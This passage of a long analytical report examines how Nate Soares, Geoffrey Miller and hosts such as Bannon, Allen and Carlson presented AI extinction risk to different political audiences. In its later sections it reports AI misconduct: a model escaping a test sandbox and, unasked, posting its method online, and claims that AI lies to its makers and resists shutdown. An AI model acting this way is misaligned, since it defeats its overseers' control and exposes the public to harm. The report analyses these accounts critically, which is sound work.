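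Someone less pessimistic than Soares, who puts the risk at Shapira's 50 percent or much lower, can still conclude from this argument that the companies should stop. Soares supported it with a survey that he cited from memory and didn't name, in which 49 percent of the field gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI "just kills us all".

But a city can close its own bridge without a rival city rushing to finish a more dangerous one, whereas AI companies and governments say they can't stop because somebody else would carry on. Soares therefore asks for an international agreement, and Bateman, whose field is foreign policy, questioned him hardest about that proposal.

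The agreement would freeze progress towards superintelligence and put the specialised chips used for training under supervision. People would keep ChatGPT, self-driving cars and narrow medical AI. Bateman worried that poorer countries would think the leading countries were stopping them from catching up. Soares replied that they could still catch up in ordinary uses of AI, and that the United States might let them use some of its chips remotely.

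Soares described several lines of defence for enforcement. Governments should first come to see that racing to build superintelligence is against their own interest. A treaty would then provide for monitoring and ways to shut down violators. If that failed, states could turn to nonviolent sabotage. He gave the example of Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme. Force would be the last resort. Bateman asked what would happen if the offender were a nuclear-armed state such as North Korea or Pakistan. Soares said that good diplomacy should keep things from getting that far, but that nations should make clear they consider superintelligence worse than "nuclear fire", since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

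That follows from his premises, but the remedy depends heavily on them. A government that thinks superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might sensibly refuse to risk a nuclear exchange over a data centre. Bateman also noted that Stuxnet only delayed Iran, which both countries later attacked.

Soares cited the agreement to ban chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a hopeful precedent. He said people sometimes ask him what happened to that scare, and the answer is that countries acted and the ozone layer healed. The comparison makes his proposal look easier to achieve than it is, because manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals and no country expected to dominate the world by making more of them.

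Tegmark's petition makes a similar demand but is easier to sign, because signatories don't have to take a view on sabotage or air strikes. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

### Did Soares change the argument for different audiences?

Soares also took his book to shows whose listeners strongly dislike Bannon. Rick Wilson interviewed him for the Lincoln Project, an anti-Trump group founded largely by former Republican strategists like Wilson, and released the episode, *AI*, on 4 November 2025. In September 2026 Soares was on *What A Day*, the news podcast of Crooked Media, a company founded by former aides to Barack Obama. These interviews are useful to compare with his Carnegie, *War Room* and *American Conservative* appearances because he was presenting the same book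 to very different audiences.

Carnegie published a full transcript, but the written evidence for the other shows is mostly short descriptions by their own staff, which reflect what the staff thought would attract listeners. The descriptions can also contain mistakes. For example, Wilson's show introduced Soares as the executive director of MIRI, though he was its president.

The central claim hardly varies. The American Conservative summarised it as a warning that the biggest AI firms are heading for machines that outdo people "across all mental tasks", and that success "likely ends humanity". This is nearly what he told Bateman, softened only by the word "likely".

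The material around the argument varies more. In Wilson's description, billionaires are racing to build "digital gods" while governments regulate AI like "a new brand of toaster". The tone is Wilson's, but Joe Allen could also have used the phrase "digital gods" on *War Room*. *What A Day* covered recent AI hacks, the wider debate about AI, and Vice President JD Vance's remarks about the end times on another podcast, according to Crooked Media's *Why The Tech World Is Spooked About AI* (2026). Talking about Trump's vice president is a natural way to introduce the subject to a liberal audience. The episode notes also gave listeners a number for calling Congress, and Bannon and Beck tell their audiences to call Congress too.

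The policy demand is harder to trace from show to show. MIRI's *Announcing*, a 2026 post about its recent work, describes the institute's public message since 2024 as the need for a global halt. The institute had just published an article in *The Hill*, a newspaper about Congress, asking the American government to lead one. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, and again at Carnegie a week later, Soares asked for an international ban. The American Conservative's description mentions no remedy, and neither do MIRI's posts about *War Room*. Two sentences of publicity aren't enough to show that he avoided the subject. But a treaty would be the most awkward part of his case for a movement that distrusts international institutions, so a cautious guest would be most tempted to leave that part out.

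China would also be an awkward topic. Soares told Bateman that Chinese officials had signalled some openness to working together, but granted that "talk is cheap". Parts of his answer would suit a nationalist audience. He said that a treaty doesn't mean trusting anyone blindly, and that stopping a rogue superintelligence anywhere on earth is a matter of national security. He also rejected the idea of winning the race to superintelligence, arguing that the first country to build it would only be the first to lose control of it. But his offer to share computing power with other countries might displease populists who want tighter limits on chip exports.

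In the Carnegie interview, Soares did not mention wages or chatbots that harm children, which were among the issues that mattered most to Bannon's viewers. He did talk about what humanity might one day become and make of "an otherwise cold universe", and said AI done right could help with other dangers. Allen has spent years warning the same viewers against such hopes. Unlike Soares, Geoffrey Miller rebuilt his case around what nationalists already believed.

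*MIRI Task 01042026* (Mazraei, 2026), a trial exercise for a job at the institute, recommends national security, competition with China and the AI arms race as themes for the right, and jobs, inequality and corporate accountability for the left. Neither set of themes appears in The American Conservative's summary. This is a rough sign that the argument was not tailored to its audience, though the exercise is an applicant's opinion and proves little by itself. Mazraei also complained that MIRI refuses to soften its message even though research finds that extinction persuades the public less than other worries do. She quoted its 2024 communications strategy, in which the writer reports advice to be more diplomatic and adds, "we're not following their advice".

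Most likely, Soares brought the same message to every show and the hosts changed the emphasis. There is good evidence for this on the extinction claim, but little on the treaty and China.

The length of an interview may have mattered more than its politics. Mazraei cited a review of Soares's mainstream appearances that found his account of the catastrophe "over-polished and too compressed", and after watching him on ABC she felt that he hadn't made clear how people would die. Soares had time to cover the breeding pens, the retries and the lines of defence with Bateman. In a short live segment, a guest can give only the conclusion and perhaps one analogy, so viewers have to get the reasoning from the book.

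## What did Geoffrey Miller change for a nationalist audience, and was it honest?

Geoffrey Miller adapted the argument to his listeners much more than Soares did, and he published the result, so anyone can compare it with the standard case. He is an evolutionary psychologist known mainly for his work on how people choose mates, and he studied neural networks as a graduate student about 35 years ago. His profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists existential risk, longevity and artificial general intelligence among his interests. At NatCon he called himself "a conservative, a patriot, and a parent".

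Miller titled his talk at the National Conservatism conference "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything". About a week later he posted the full text on the Forum and on LessWrong, a site where much of the argument about AI extinction first developed. The LessWrong version is geoffreymiller's *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), and the conference has since released a video of the talk. Miller told readers that most AI safety advocates lean left and were ignoring possible allies in the party that controlled the government. About 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff. He wrote that he had tried to "meet them where they are" when addressing the conference audience.

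### Assuming that humanity survives

Miller told the audience that superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Extinction came first but took up only about a seventh of the text. He said many people "seem weirdly unconcerned" about it because they find it too speculative or distant, so for the rest of the talk he assumed that humanity survives and the AI industry gets its best-case scenario.

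This was a sensible way to organise 15 minutes. A listener who thinks extinction is science fiction can ignore most of what Soares says, but would still have to answer Miller on jobs and families. But Miller left out much of the industry's best case, including the cures for disease that techno-optimists promise. He returned to that subject in March 2026, arguing in a Forum post that superintelligence won't "magically cure all diseases".

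His remedy, a global shutdown of all superintelligence development, fits some of the five harms better than others. On education, his evidence was that students already use chatbots to cheat, so he had gone back to paper-and-pencil tests. A ban on superintelligence would not remove those chatbots. He also warned that superintelligent tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values". That complaint is about who chooses the values, and a company could meet it by selling a conservative tutor. Before Miller posted his text, a LessWrong commenter called dr_s had made this point about NatCon's speakers in general. He thought many of their complaints amounted to AI disagreeing with them politically, which a developer can easily change without making anything safer. Miller replied by asking how many Trump supporters dr_s had talked to about AI.

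The part about work is the longest and strongest. Miller accepted economists' usual answer to fears about automation, that new technology creates new jobs, but said other AI systems would fill those jobs too, since they could learn any new task faster than a person could retrain. People would then depend on welfare funded by taxes on AI companies. He put the cost at $20 trillion a year, which is nearly $60,000 for every American, and asked how long the companies would keep paying. One Forum commenter, who disliked National Conservatism, thought this question should appeal even more to the left.

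Miller has made the social part of the argument elsewhere. In *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, an interview with Keller, he predicted that mass unemployment would bring a loss of self-esteem, meaning and sexual attraction, and would make the upheavals of the late 1960s look trivial. At NatCon he made the same argument by describing husbands who were no longer breadwinners and mothers who had become "welfare queens".

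On marriage, Miller claimed that the big AI companies want users to have their most intimate relationships with AI. Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer on AI risk, said this didn't even feel true. Sotala accepted that the companion characters in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, were "undeniably sketchy". But OpenAI seemed surprised at how attached users had become to an older model, and the main chatbots at the time refused sexual role-play. After another commenter brought up Mark Zuckerberg's plans for Meta, Sotala conceded that the description fitted two large companies. Miller had told his audience that he advises Keeper, a matchmaking start-up that he said uses narrow AI and isn't trying to build superintelligence.

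### Does knowing more about AI raise p(doom)?

In the short part on extinction, Miller said that "the more you know about AI, the higher your p(doom)". He said that most AI safety experts put theirs at 20 percent or more, and that many, including him, put it well over 50 percent. He also said that almost everyone in AI understands that building superintelligence means playing Russian roulette with the species, and that they disagree only about whether the revolver has one round or five.

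One round in six chambers is a 17 percent chance of death, and five rounds is 83 percent, so Miller was saying that almost everyone in the field puts the risk at 17 percent or higher. But in the survey that Soares cited to Bateman, about half of the field put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or less. Miller also said that "every single CEO of a major AI company" had warned of serious extinction risk, and named four. Those four have given such warnings, but he left out Zuckerberg.

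On the Forum, a commenter called Arepo, who was glad Miller had given the talk, challenged the claim about knowledge. Arepo pointed out that thousands of people at Google, Meta and elsewhere are building these systems. These people probably outnumber the pessimists and understand the technology better on average. Campaigners publicise it when a famous researcher becomes more worried, but nobody has much reason to publicise a researcher who reads the arguments and remains unconvinced.

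Miller then narrowed his claim, writing that to be strictly accurate he should have said p(doom) rises with knowledge of AI risks and AI safety. He added that developers have strong incentives not to learn much about the dangers, because they could lose their peace of mind, salaries and shares if they did.

The narrower claim is probably true but proves much less, and the NatCon audience heard only the broad version. Arepo answered that people who have never thought about the subject start near zero, so almost any reading will raise their estimate, but this doesn't show that further study keeps raising it. People who are already worried also read more. Theology students are more likely than most people to believe in God, but that is poor evidence that studying theology leads to the truth. Miller's point about incentives is reasonable, but it explains why developers might be wrong without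 showing that they are.

### AI systems as immigrants

Miller's most distinctive argument compared AI to mass immigration. He said national conservatives oppose mass immigration by people who want American jobs or welfare but don't share American traditions. The Trump administration wanted stronger borders against foreigners, he argued, yet was "giddy with delight" about companies growing alien intelligences in American data centres. He warned that a few such systems could soon become billions, and that they would take people's jobs but never assimilate, marry or go to church.

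Miller's comparison of AI to immigrants keeps two parts of the standard case. Software can copy itself, and Soares also warned Bateman about a system that spreads across the internet. Researchers also use "alien" for minds that training has shaped in ways nobody chose. Miller added a charge of inconsistency. A nationalist who supports strict immigration control would need some reason to accept a much larger supply of cheap labour from Silicon Valley. Joe Allen made the same comparison a year later in Dallas, when he spoke of "algorithmic immigrants".

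The economic argument applies better to AI than to people. Immigrants rent homes and buy food, so they create jobs as well as compete for them, while an AI system needs little beyond chips and electricity. But when Miller warns that immigrants are "out-breeding our native populations", he asks listeners to endorse a hostile picture of real people before they consider AI. It also describes them poorly, since immigrants' children in the United States mostly grow up speaking English and many marry outside their parents' group. Listeners who reject that picture have no reason to find the comparison frightening.

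The comparison also misleads listeners about the remedy. Migrants choose to come from abroad, but American companies build these systems at home, so border controls wouldn't keep them out. Each copy also needs expensive hardware, which the companies own. Governments can count and inspect that hardware, which is why Soares wants specialised chips supervised, but a listener thinking about birth rates is unlikely to consider that remedy.

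Miller's comparison of AI to immigrants also changes the danger. In the standard account, as Soares put it to Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect". Miller's version makes AI a rival for jobs and territory, a milder threat that nationalists already think they know how to handle. An AI system that had truly assimilated would be close to what alignment researchers are trying to build. Miller said flatly that these systems won't assimilate, so he assumed the answer to the hardest question in the field. If a company told the same audience that its model was patriotic and Christian, the comparison wouldn't help them judge whether that was true.

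### Superintelligence as a false god

Miller told NatCon that most American AI developers are liberal atheists who view traditional religion with "bemused contempt" and put their faith in a coming superintelligence instead. He said they speak of summoning a "sand-god", because chips made from sand would make possible a superintelligence that is all-knowing and all-powerful. It would offer no real love or mercy, he said, but it might demand that people have no other gods.

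Like the standard case, this argument involves a gap in power, since people could neither check nor overrule such a system. It adds an objection that would remain even if the engineers succeeded, because a believer thinks worshipping a machine is wrong however safe and obedient it is. Soares's argument depends on something going wrong, so a technical solution to misalignment would answer it, but wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to idolatry.

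Others on the right were using the same image. A Blaze Media piece divided the "AI war" into a material front (water, electricity and jobs) and a spiritual front, which included the question of whether people are creating a god.

The weak point is Miller's claim about what AI developers believe. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the head of Anthropic, discusses the joke at Bay Area parties that AI researchers are "building God". She writes that nobody she has met means it literally or thinks they are making something divine. She has a reason to make her colleagues sound sensible, but she also knows many of the people whom Miller described from outside.

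Some people who don't share Miller's politics partly support his description. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, sees religion-like beliefs and rituals in the technology world. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he recalls his teacher, an atheist rabbi, joking that he had always said there is no God but never said there wouldn't be one in future. Religious language is also common among people who fear the technology. AP's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whom Miller cited as an authority on extinction risk, predicting that religion "will be in trouble" if people create other thinking beings. Talking about AI in religious terms is therefore poor evidence that someone worships it.

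"Godlike" can also mean either as powerful as a god or worthy of worship. A machine could have that power without being all-knowing, and without anyone thinking it deserved worship. Miller's conclusion that superintelligence would ruin religion depends on the second meaning, but he gave no evidence that believers would abandon their faith for a machine.

Miller was wrong to include the Rationalists, the community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, alongside venture capitalists and accelerationists in his list of the cult's members. Many Rationalists want superintelligence stopped, and some were making that case years before his talk. In his first comment on the text, Sotala wrote that much of it seemed to be "demonizing anyone associated with building AI", including much of the AI safety community. He expected anyone it persuaded to discount the people who had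 worked hardest on the problem.

Miller stood by what he had said, replying that a large part of the community was naive and that "bad actors in the AI industry" were manipulating it. He thought technical safety work had no prospect of slowing development and that companies often used it to look responsible. Another commenter defended the talk, saying it explained extinction risk, an idea from the safety community, and so prepared conservatives to listen to people such as Soares.

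### Racing off a cliff

Miller answered the accelerationists' point about China by saying that the two countries are "racing off a cliff", not up a mountain to rule the world, and that only the AI would win. He argued that a superintelligence built by Americans would ruin everything Americans value. Xi Jinping, he said, might likewise realize that a Chinese one would take all power from the Communist Party and become an "ASI-emperor".

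This is close to the standard reply. Bateman and Soares made much the same argument that month, and Miller had used it with a different audience. He was a guest on Shapira's *Doom Debates* in July 2025, in an episode titled *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, which has a chapter headed "China cooperation: 'Whoever builds ASI first loses'".

At NatCon, Miller added an appeal that doesn't depend on Chinese goodwill, since people who think the Communist Party cares only about power can still believe that it wouldn't want to hand that power to a machine. He also openly called for "strict AI regulations and treaties" and aggressive enforcement before an audience full of people who distrust international institutions. It is uncertain whether Soares also raised a treaty on *War Room*.

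He then made a stronger claim, based on game theory, that once both countries see the danger, they can "easily coordinate" on stopping and neither would be tempted to cheat. A simple model shows that this is only partly right. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence escapes control and destroys both countries, in which case each loses D. If it stays under control, the country that built it gains W and the other loses L. If both countries stop, each gets zero.

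If China has stopped, America gains by racing only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, where p is the risk that racing ends in destruction, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from destruction. This requires p to be less than W/(W + D), which is about 1 percent if destruction is 100 times as bad as winning is good. At any higher risk, neither country has a reason to break a joint halt, so Miller is right about cheating even for people far less pessimistic than he is.

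If China is racing anyway, America faces roughly the same risk of destruction whether it races or not, and racing gives it some chance of winning if the machine stays under control. Racing is then the better choice at any p below 100 percent, unless a second competitor makes disaster much more likely. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which both countries stop and one in which both race. For both to stop, each government has to believe that p is above the threshold and be confident that the other has stopped, which requires inspections. Miller didn't explain how to achieve either condition. A LessWrong commenter doubted that nationalists, some of whom want to leave the United Nations, would ever support joint controls with China on computing power.

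The cliff also conflicts with the rest of the talk. Miller spent most of his time on a future in which people survive and the AI companies control what children learn. In that future somebody has won the race, and his audience would care a great deal whether the winner was American or Chinese. His reply on China works only if AI escapes everyone's control, a possibility he had set aside near the beginning because people found it hard to believe.

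### Calling developers evil

As well as laws, Miller wanted a global campaign to stigmatise and ostracise anyone trying to build superintelligence. He asked people to treat its developers as "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith" who had also betrayed humanity. Superintelligence itself, he said, was "world-historically evil".

Miller already held this view before NatCon. In *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, Shapira put Miller's phrase "It's frankly evil" in the title of the July interview and reported Miller's p(doom) as 50 percent. Miller's words about treason and apostasy were new, at least compared with Shapira's description of the interview.

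On LessWrong, Miller told Sotala that people needed to "morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI". Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, objected that the top priority should be an accurate public understanding of the risks. He also thought "associated with" was far too broad, since it could include people who work on self-driving cars or even people trying to stop dangerous AI.

Miller asked what eight billion well-informed people would do. He thought waiting for the next election and hoping to outvote the industry's lobbyists would be too slow. Developers are making fortunes, he argued, and critics who can't take away their salaries can at least take away their prestige. He said he was not calling for violence.

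The two ended up with fairly similar views. Habryka supported stigma for people responsible for frontier development, along with regulation and financial pressure. Miller called this "very reasonable" and said he largely agreed. He did not object to narrow AI, and wished there were a better term for the companies "trying to build a Sand God".

A commenter called Matrice doubted that ostracism would work, because AI developers mostly mix with other developers and technology enthusiasts, and suggested boycotting the companies instead. Miller thought it virtually impossible to get hundreds of millions of people to give up Gmail or Windows, and for ostracism he was relying on people who know developers personally. But few people at NatCon, a nationalist conference in Washington, have close friends at OpenAI. Their disapproval would do little social harm to a developer in San Francisco, who might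 even boast about it. They did have political influence, and Miller also asked them to use it against the industry's lobbyists.

Habryka and Miller had argued about Miller's posts on X the day before he posted the text, in a thread about press coverage of the conference. Habryka said the posts broke the norms of reasonable discussion and were "overly aggressive". Miller answered that X is for "influence, persuasion, and impact", and that he was comfortable using different styles in different places. The activist Charlie Kirk had just been shot dead, and Miller said he would not accept anyone describing strong words as aggression that day. Habryka, who had written his comment before hearing the news, said that words can obviously be aggressive.

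Habryka also accused Miller of having called for violence, which Miller said he had never done in 80,000 posts. Habryka searched for a few minutes, found nothing that obviously crossed the line, and apologised in case he was wrong. Another participant looked and found mostly posts against violence. Still, "traitor" is a dangerous word to use about named companies and their staff, because it suggests a crime that deserves severe punishment and a speaker can't control how every listener acts on it.

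### Did he mean what he said?

A Forum commenter named David asked Miller whether he actually opposed transhumanism or atheism. David thought that if Miller didn't, it was "a bit disrespectful and manipulative" for him to talk to conservatives as though he shared their fears.

Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for several decades but now called himself an agnostic, because he saw a slight chance that the world is a simulation, whose programmers would be much like gods to humans. He thought too many atheists in AI safety had been too dismissive of religion to reach religious people. He did not object to genetic screening of embryos or various kinds of reproductive technology, and he was happy with gradual genetic improvement. But he opposed replacing human beings with machines, and he thought transhumanism had become mixed up with a wish to do so and with contempt for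 human beings as they are.

That position is coherent, and Miller could have explained it honestly at NatCon in two sentences. He never claimed to be a Christian there, but he did say "apostates to our faith", which most people in the room would have taken to mean a faith he shared. He also listed "reproductive tech" among the things that would help to ruin marriage, without mentioning that he accepts some of it. These phrases gave a false impression of his beliefs, although his fear of superintelligence was real and he had expressed it just as strongly to secular audiences.

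The same question came up about his *War Room* interview two weeks later. Miller posted the video on the Forum and asked readers, especially right-leaning effective altruists, which points were most and least compelling. A commenter named Tobias quoted him as speaking, about 12 minutes in, of "an ambition, even a prayer" for the AI developers, and Miller didn't dispute the quotation.

Tobias thought many viewers would take the prayer literally and would suspect Miller of faking if they later learned that he practised no religion. He advised Miller to say openly that he wasn't a Christian and to present himself as "the outsider who gets us". Miller has also talked publicly about polyamory, including in Manifold's interview *Geoffrey Miller*, and his username on X includes "poly".

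Miller cited the saying that there are no atheists in foxholes, and said an agnostic facing extinction may pray, literally or figuratively. He explained that "poly" refers partly to polyamory and partly to polygenic traits (those influenced by many genes), which he has studied. He considered himself "credibly an insider to the conservative right" because of his posts and followers.

Agnostics can pray, but the reply didn't answer Tobias's question about what viewers would believe about Miller. Being a conservative insider doesn't answer it either, because a person can be conservative on immigration and free speech without sharing the religion of *War Room*'s viewers. The practical risk is greatest on marriage. At NatCon, Miller warned that people with AI partners would have no need for monogamy, and an opponent could discredit him just by playing the polyamory interview next to that line.

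Miller posted his script publicly, explained that he had written it to fit conservatives' beliefs, and answered his critics under his own name. Someone trying to manipulate an audience secretly would be unlikely to do that. But he gave the explanation to effective altruists and Rationalists, while the people he was trying to persuade heard only the talk.

### Could the argument push liberals towards AI?

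Miller opened his post by writing that stopping reckless AI development should be "a human issue, not a partisan issue". Sotala pointed out that the talk then treated AI as something liberals were inflicting on conservatives. Liberals who heard it might see AI as a useful tool against conservatives. Others with no firm view might support AI simply because conservatives hated it.

Miller answered that he wanted his arguments to appeal about equally to people with different values. He said he had talked about the dignity of work and the sanctity of marriage because conservatives tend to care more about them. He would talk to liberals about the gap between AI trillionaires and the unemployed.

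Sotala did not object to Miller choosing topics his audience cared about, and had expected to recommend the post strongly for that reason. But it bothered him that Miller had also named an enemy. Sotala suggested telling conservatives that even liberals had begun to worry about people falling into delusional relationships with chatbots, and that "on this issue, they are with us". That would keep the concern about marriage and use liberals' worry to support it.

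Most of Miller's section on work would still work after this kind of rewriting, since it depends on who owns the machines and who pays the taxes. His warning about leftist tutors would lose most of its content without the partisan claim. Liberals can also hear the version meant for conservatives, because the talk is on YouTube and reporters quoted it.

The partisan story is also wrong about the industry. Miller ended by accusing lobbyists of seducing the administration into letting "our political enemies" summon demons. But the tech right, which wants AI built fast, was allied with Trump. The companion feature that best fits Miller's warning about marriage came from Musk's company, and one LessWrong commenter noted that Musk had created Grok to be the "anti-woke" AI.

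## How did hosts restate what their guests said?

Geoffrey Miller rewrote the argument himself before any host repeated it. Other guests left that to the hosts, who did it when introducing them, summing up their answers and talking about AI after they had gone. Two long machine-made transcripts from April 2026 show this happening, exchange by exchange, as Steve Bannon talks to Joe Allen on *War Room* and Megyn Kelly interviews Tristan Harris. For Tucker Carlson, and for Bannon in 2025, the evidence consists of short quotations in the press, some of which were not replies to an AI safety guest. Allen had been explaining AI to Bannon's viewers for about five years by then, so Bannon's phrases can rarely be traced to a particular interview.

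### A machine with a will

An AI system can be misaligned without having any inner life, and Nate Soares's argument doesn't depend on whether it feels anything.

Carlson gave a different account on 20 May 2025, when he was talking to Shawn Ryan, a former Navy SEAL with his own podcast. According to Sportskeeda, a sports and entertainment site, Carlson said AI was "already at this point beyond human control" and was lying to the people who created it, "which suggests consciousness". He said he had learned this from people involved in AI, whom he didn't name.

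Soares warns about a future system that nobody could stop, but Carlson spoke as if that system already existed. Carlson also treated lying as a sign of consciousness. Models had misled people in tests, but a poker program also bluffs, because bluffing wins money, and nobody thinks it is conscious.

Bringing in consciousness made the warning easier to reject. Ryan answered that AI wouldn't develop its own consciousness and make decisions for people, because humans build it and feed it information. That is a reasonable reply to Carlson, but it doesn't address Soares's argument. Carlson then came closer to the standard argument. He said he had asked one of the most powerful people in AI why nobody could just turn it off, and the person answered that people couldn't be sure the machine was telling the truth about its power source. Soares also expects a capable system to resist being shut down,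 though in 2025 people could have checked a machine's power supply without relying on what it told them.

Bannon developed his version over a single *War Room* segment on 8 April 2026, recorded in StationLM's *Episode 5284* (2026). Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company was giving it only to selected firms. Bannon opened with Skynet, the computer network that becomes self-aware in the *Terminator* films. Allen, now a guest, explained that nobody had taught Mythos to attack particular browsers or operating systems and that it had picked up the ability in training. Bannon restated this as "It taught itself how to do this", and added that the model was still working to perfect its skill.

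The first half of that is a fair summary. A model acquiring an ability nobody planned is good evidence for Soares's claim that engineers don't choose everything they get. The second half suggests that the model has ambition, but a finished model improves only if the company trains it further, not by practising on its own.

Bannon then asked whether Anthropic had lost control of its "Frankenstein". Allen said the company could still turn Mythos off and limit its connections to the outside world, but nobody had complete control over what it did once it was running. After a commercial break, Bannon twice told viewers that Anthropic was saying it couldn't control the model, without mentioning the controls Allen had described.

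Allen's own account of the Mythos test was also incomplete. He said that the model had broken out of a closed test environment and emailed an engineer who was eating a sandwich on a park bench, and he took this as a sign of an "internal drive" to escape. In Anthropic's account, the model had been following an instruction to try to escape and send the researcher a message. Allen didn't tell *War Room*'s viewers about that instruction, or about the more worrying part of the test, in which the model went on to post details of its method on public websites without being asked.

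### What Allen believes

Allen understands the extinction argument better than the other hosts, but he told Transformer that he was never convinced AI would lead to collective ruin, as the people he calls "doomers" believe. He thought their warnings were exaggerated but compelling enough to build a social movement on. His own objection is to transhumanism, which he considers common among Silicon Valley's leaders and a particular threat to Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation.

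Allen doesn't hide that he considers the warnings behind his movement exaggerated, and his fear of transhumanism gives him a separate reason to oppose the same companies. His use of those warnings may therefore be less cynical than it seems. He also told Transformer that people no longer needed waking up to AI itself, but to the "false narratives, exaggerated narratives, manipulative narratives" about it.

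As an interviewer, Allen let Shapira make the extinction case in the field's own terms. Shapira reposted their *War Room* interview on *Doom Debates* on 13 January 2026 with a list of chapters. They reach Shapira's p(doom) about four minutes in. The chapter on how an AI would take over lasts less than two minutes, while the one on benchmarks and the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, lasts more than six. That left Shapira little time to explain the takeover, the step that sceptics find hardest to believe.

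In the April segment, Allen gave Bannon's viewers a good summary of how companies make these models. He said that engineers grow a "digital brain" and no longer write each ability by hand. This is close to Soares's comparison with breeding animals and is probably the most important technical idea in the case.

He was less careful with numbers and with words like "mind". He said Mythos had 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, though Anthropic had not published a figure. He also said it had "a mind of its own" and had developed its own intentions. Researchers use similar shorthand among themselves, but Bannon had just compared the model to Skynet, so viewers had good reason to take these words literally.

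Still, Allen warned that people often overstate such cases. He gave Anthropic some credit for not releasing the model to the public, though he opposes almost everything the company is trying to do. On most points in that segment, he made Bannon's claims more accurate.

### Extinction becomes replacement

In Soares's argument, people die as a side effect, which could happen even if everyone who built the machine loved humanity.

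Bannon described a danger that people had chosen to create. In late December 2025, about three months after Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky appeared on his show, he gave an interview to Jon Stokes, who runs the technical side of an AI start-up and doesn't believe in superintelligence. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Stokes quotes him as saying, "We are summoning the demon in a very primal way." Bannon explained that the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God, and that "now this is man doing it". Stokes took him to mean that AI is part of a larger, blasphemous transhumanist project.

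Stokes is partly right to think Bannon is talking about the same threat as Yudkowsky and Soares, an alien superintelligence without feeling or morals. Technologists were using the phrase about summoning a demon long before Bannon adopted it, including Elon Musk in 2014. In the metaphor, the summoner expects to command the demon and fails, much as Soares expects AI companies to fail to control superintelligence. Bannon also kept the idea that there may be only one chance, telling Stokes that once people are on this path "it can't be reversed".

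A demon hates people, but Yudkowsky wrote in his best-known sentence on the subject, which Stokes quotes, that the AI neither hates nor loves you. Bannon's religious objection also differs from the technical one because, like Miller's warning about a false god, it would still apply if the machine were perfectly obedient.

The word "existential" changed in the same way. AI safety researchers use it for threats to human survival, but at the 2025 National Conservatism conference, the conservative activist Rachel Bovard called transhumanism "an existential threat to human dignity". A society could lose its dignity, in her sense, with everyone still alive. Bovard told Stokes that she welcomed AI as a tool to help people and was "not a complete doomer", so she wasn't trying to restate the extinction claim. But a listener who had heard Soares on *War Room* that month could easily have assumed the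 two were warning about the same thing.

Restating extinction as replacement has some basis in fact, because a few people in technology say they would welcome machines as humanity's successors. Harris gave Kelly a weaker example. He said that when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should endure, Thiel stuttered for 17 seconds and couldn't answer clearly. Thiel hesitated, but then said yes.

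### A crime by a small elite

Soares blames the companies for racing, but he predicts a technical failure. In his view, nobody yet knows how to give a powerful system the right goals, however honest or clever its makers are.

Bannon talks much more about the makers, whom he calls "broligarchs". On 6 November 2025 he told his audience that the industry's "boy geniuses" had never accomplished anything and were, outside a very narrow area of technology, "completely and totally incompetent". Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, published the excerpt with a video clip as *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025). In the clip, Bannon also said, "These people are out of control," applying to the men who own AI a phrase that the standard case for AI risk applies to the machine. He complained that the country had bet its economy on them.

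The AI safety guests did not give him this idea, since he was already calling Musk "evil" in the dispute over visas for skilled workers. His view of how much power the owners had did change during 2025. In January he told Inskeep that the billionaires at Trump's inauguration weren't buying influence, because Trump had beaten them and was showing them off as trophies. By December he was asking Stokes whether the "tech bros" or the American people were going to "run the deal".

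That is a fair question to draw from Soares's argument, since a few companies are taking a risk on behalf of everyone else. But calling the owners incompetent suggests that better people could build superintelligence safely. Soares thinks nobody can at present, so replacing them wouldn't help.

Bannon also suggested that powerful people had kept the technical problem from his audience, though Anthropic had announced it publicly. In the April segment, he said that some people at the White House had known about Mythos for six or seven weeks. He wondered, without offering evidence, whether it lay behind talk of "super weapons" in the war with Iran.

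Stokes thinks populists use many complaints about AI mainly to loosen the billionaires' hold on power. He says Bannon will tell any reporter that data centres are draining the aquifers. Stokes puts their share of American freshwater consumption at about 0.2 percent, however. Their effect on a dry district can be larger. The aquifer claim has nothing to do with misalignment, and a listener who learns it is weak may trust the rest of the case less.

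*War Room* doesn't take a consistent position on jobs. It also features Wynton Hall of Breitbart News, the website Bannon used to run, who says that advocates of redistribution use fear of job losses to promote it. His suspicion would apply to some of the AI safety guests. Miller offers his forecast that millions of workers will need welfare as a reason not to build superintelligence, but it could also be used to argue for heavy taxes on AI companies. On Kelly's show, Harris openly suggested that the public should receive dividends from AI, as Norwegians benefit from their country's oil fund.

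### A global halt becomes national oversight

When Jon Bateman introduced Soares on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast, he described Soares's remedy as "a binding freeze on most advanced AI research" and called it controversial. He stated the demand without softening it, then questioned it.

The demand in Bannon's April segment was much smaller. When Bannon asked what people should do, Allen said the solution was always harder than the problem. He mentioned two proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, among others, wanted the Department of Energy to look inside AI companies, since it already handles nuclear security. Sam Altman suggested giving the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests models. Allen had doubts about both, but said whichever agency did it should be accountable to the public. Neither he nor Bannon mentioned a treaty or a halt.

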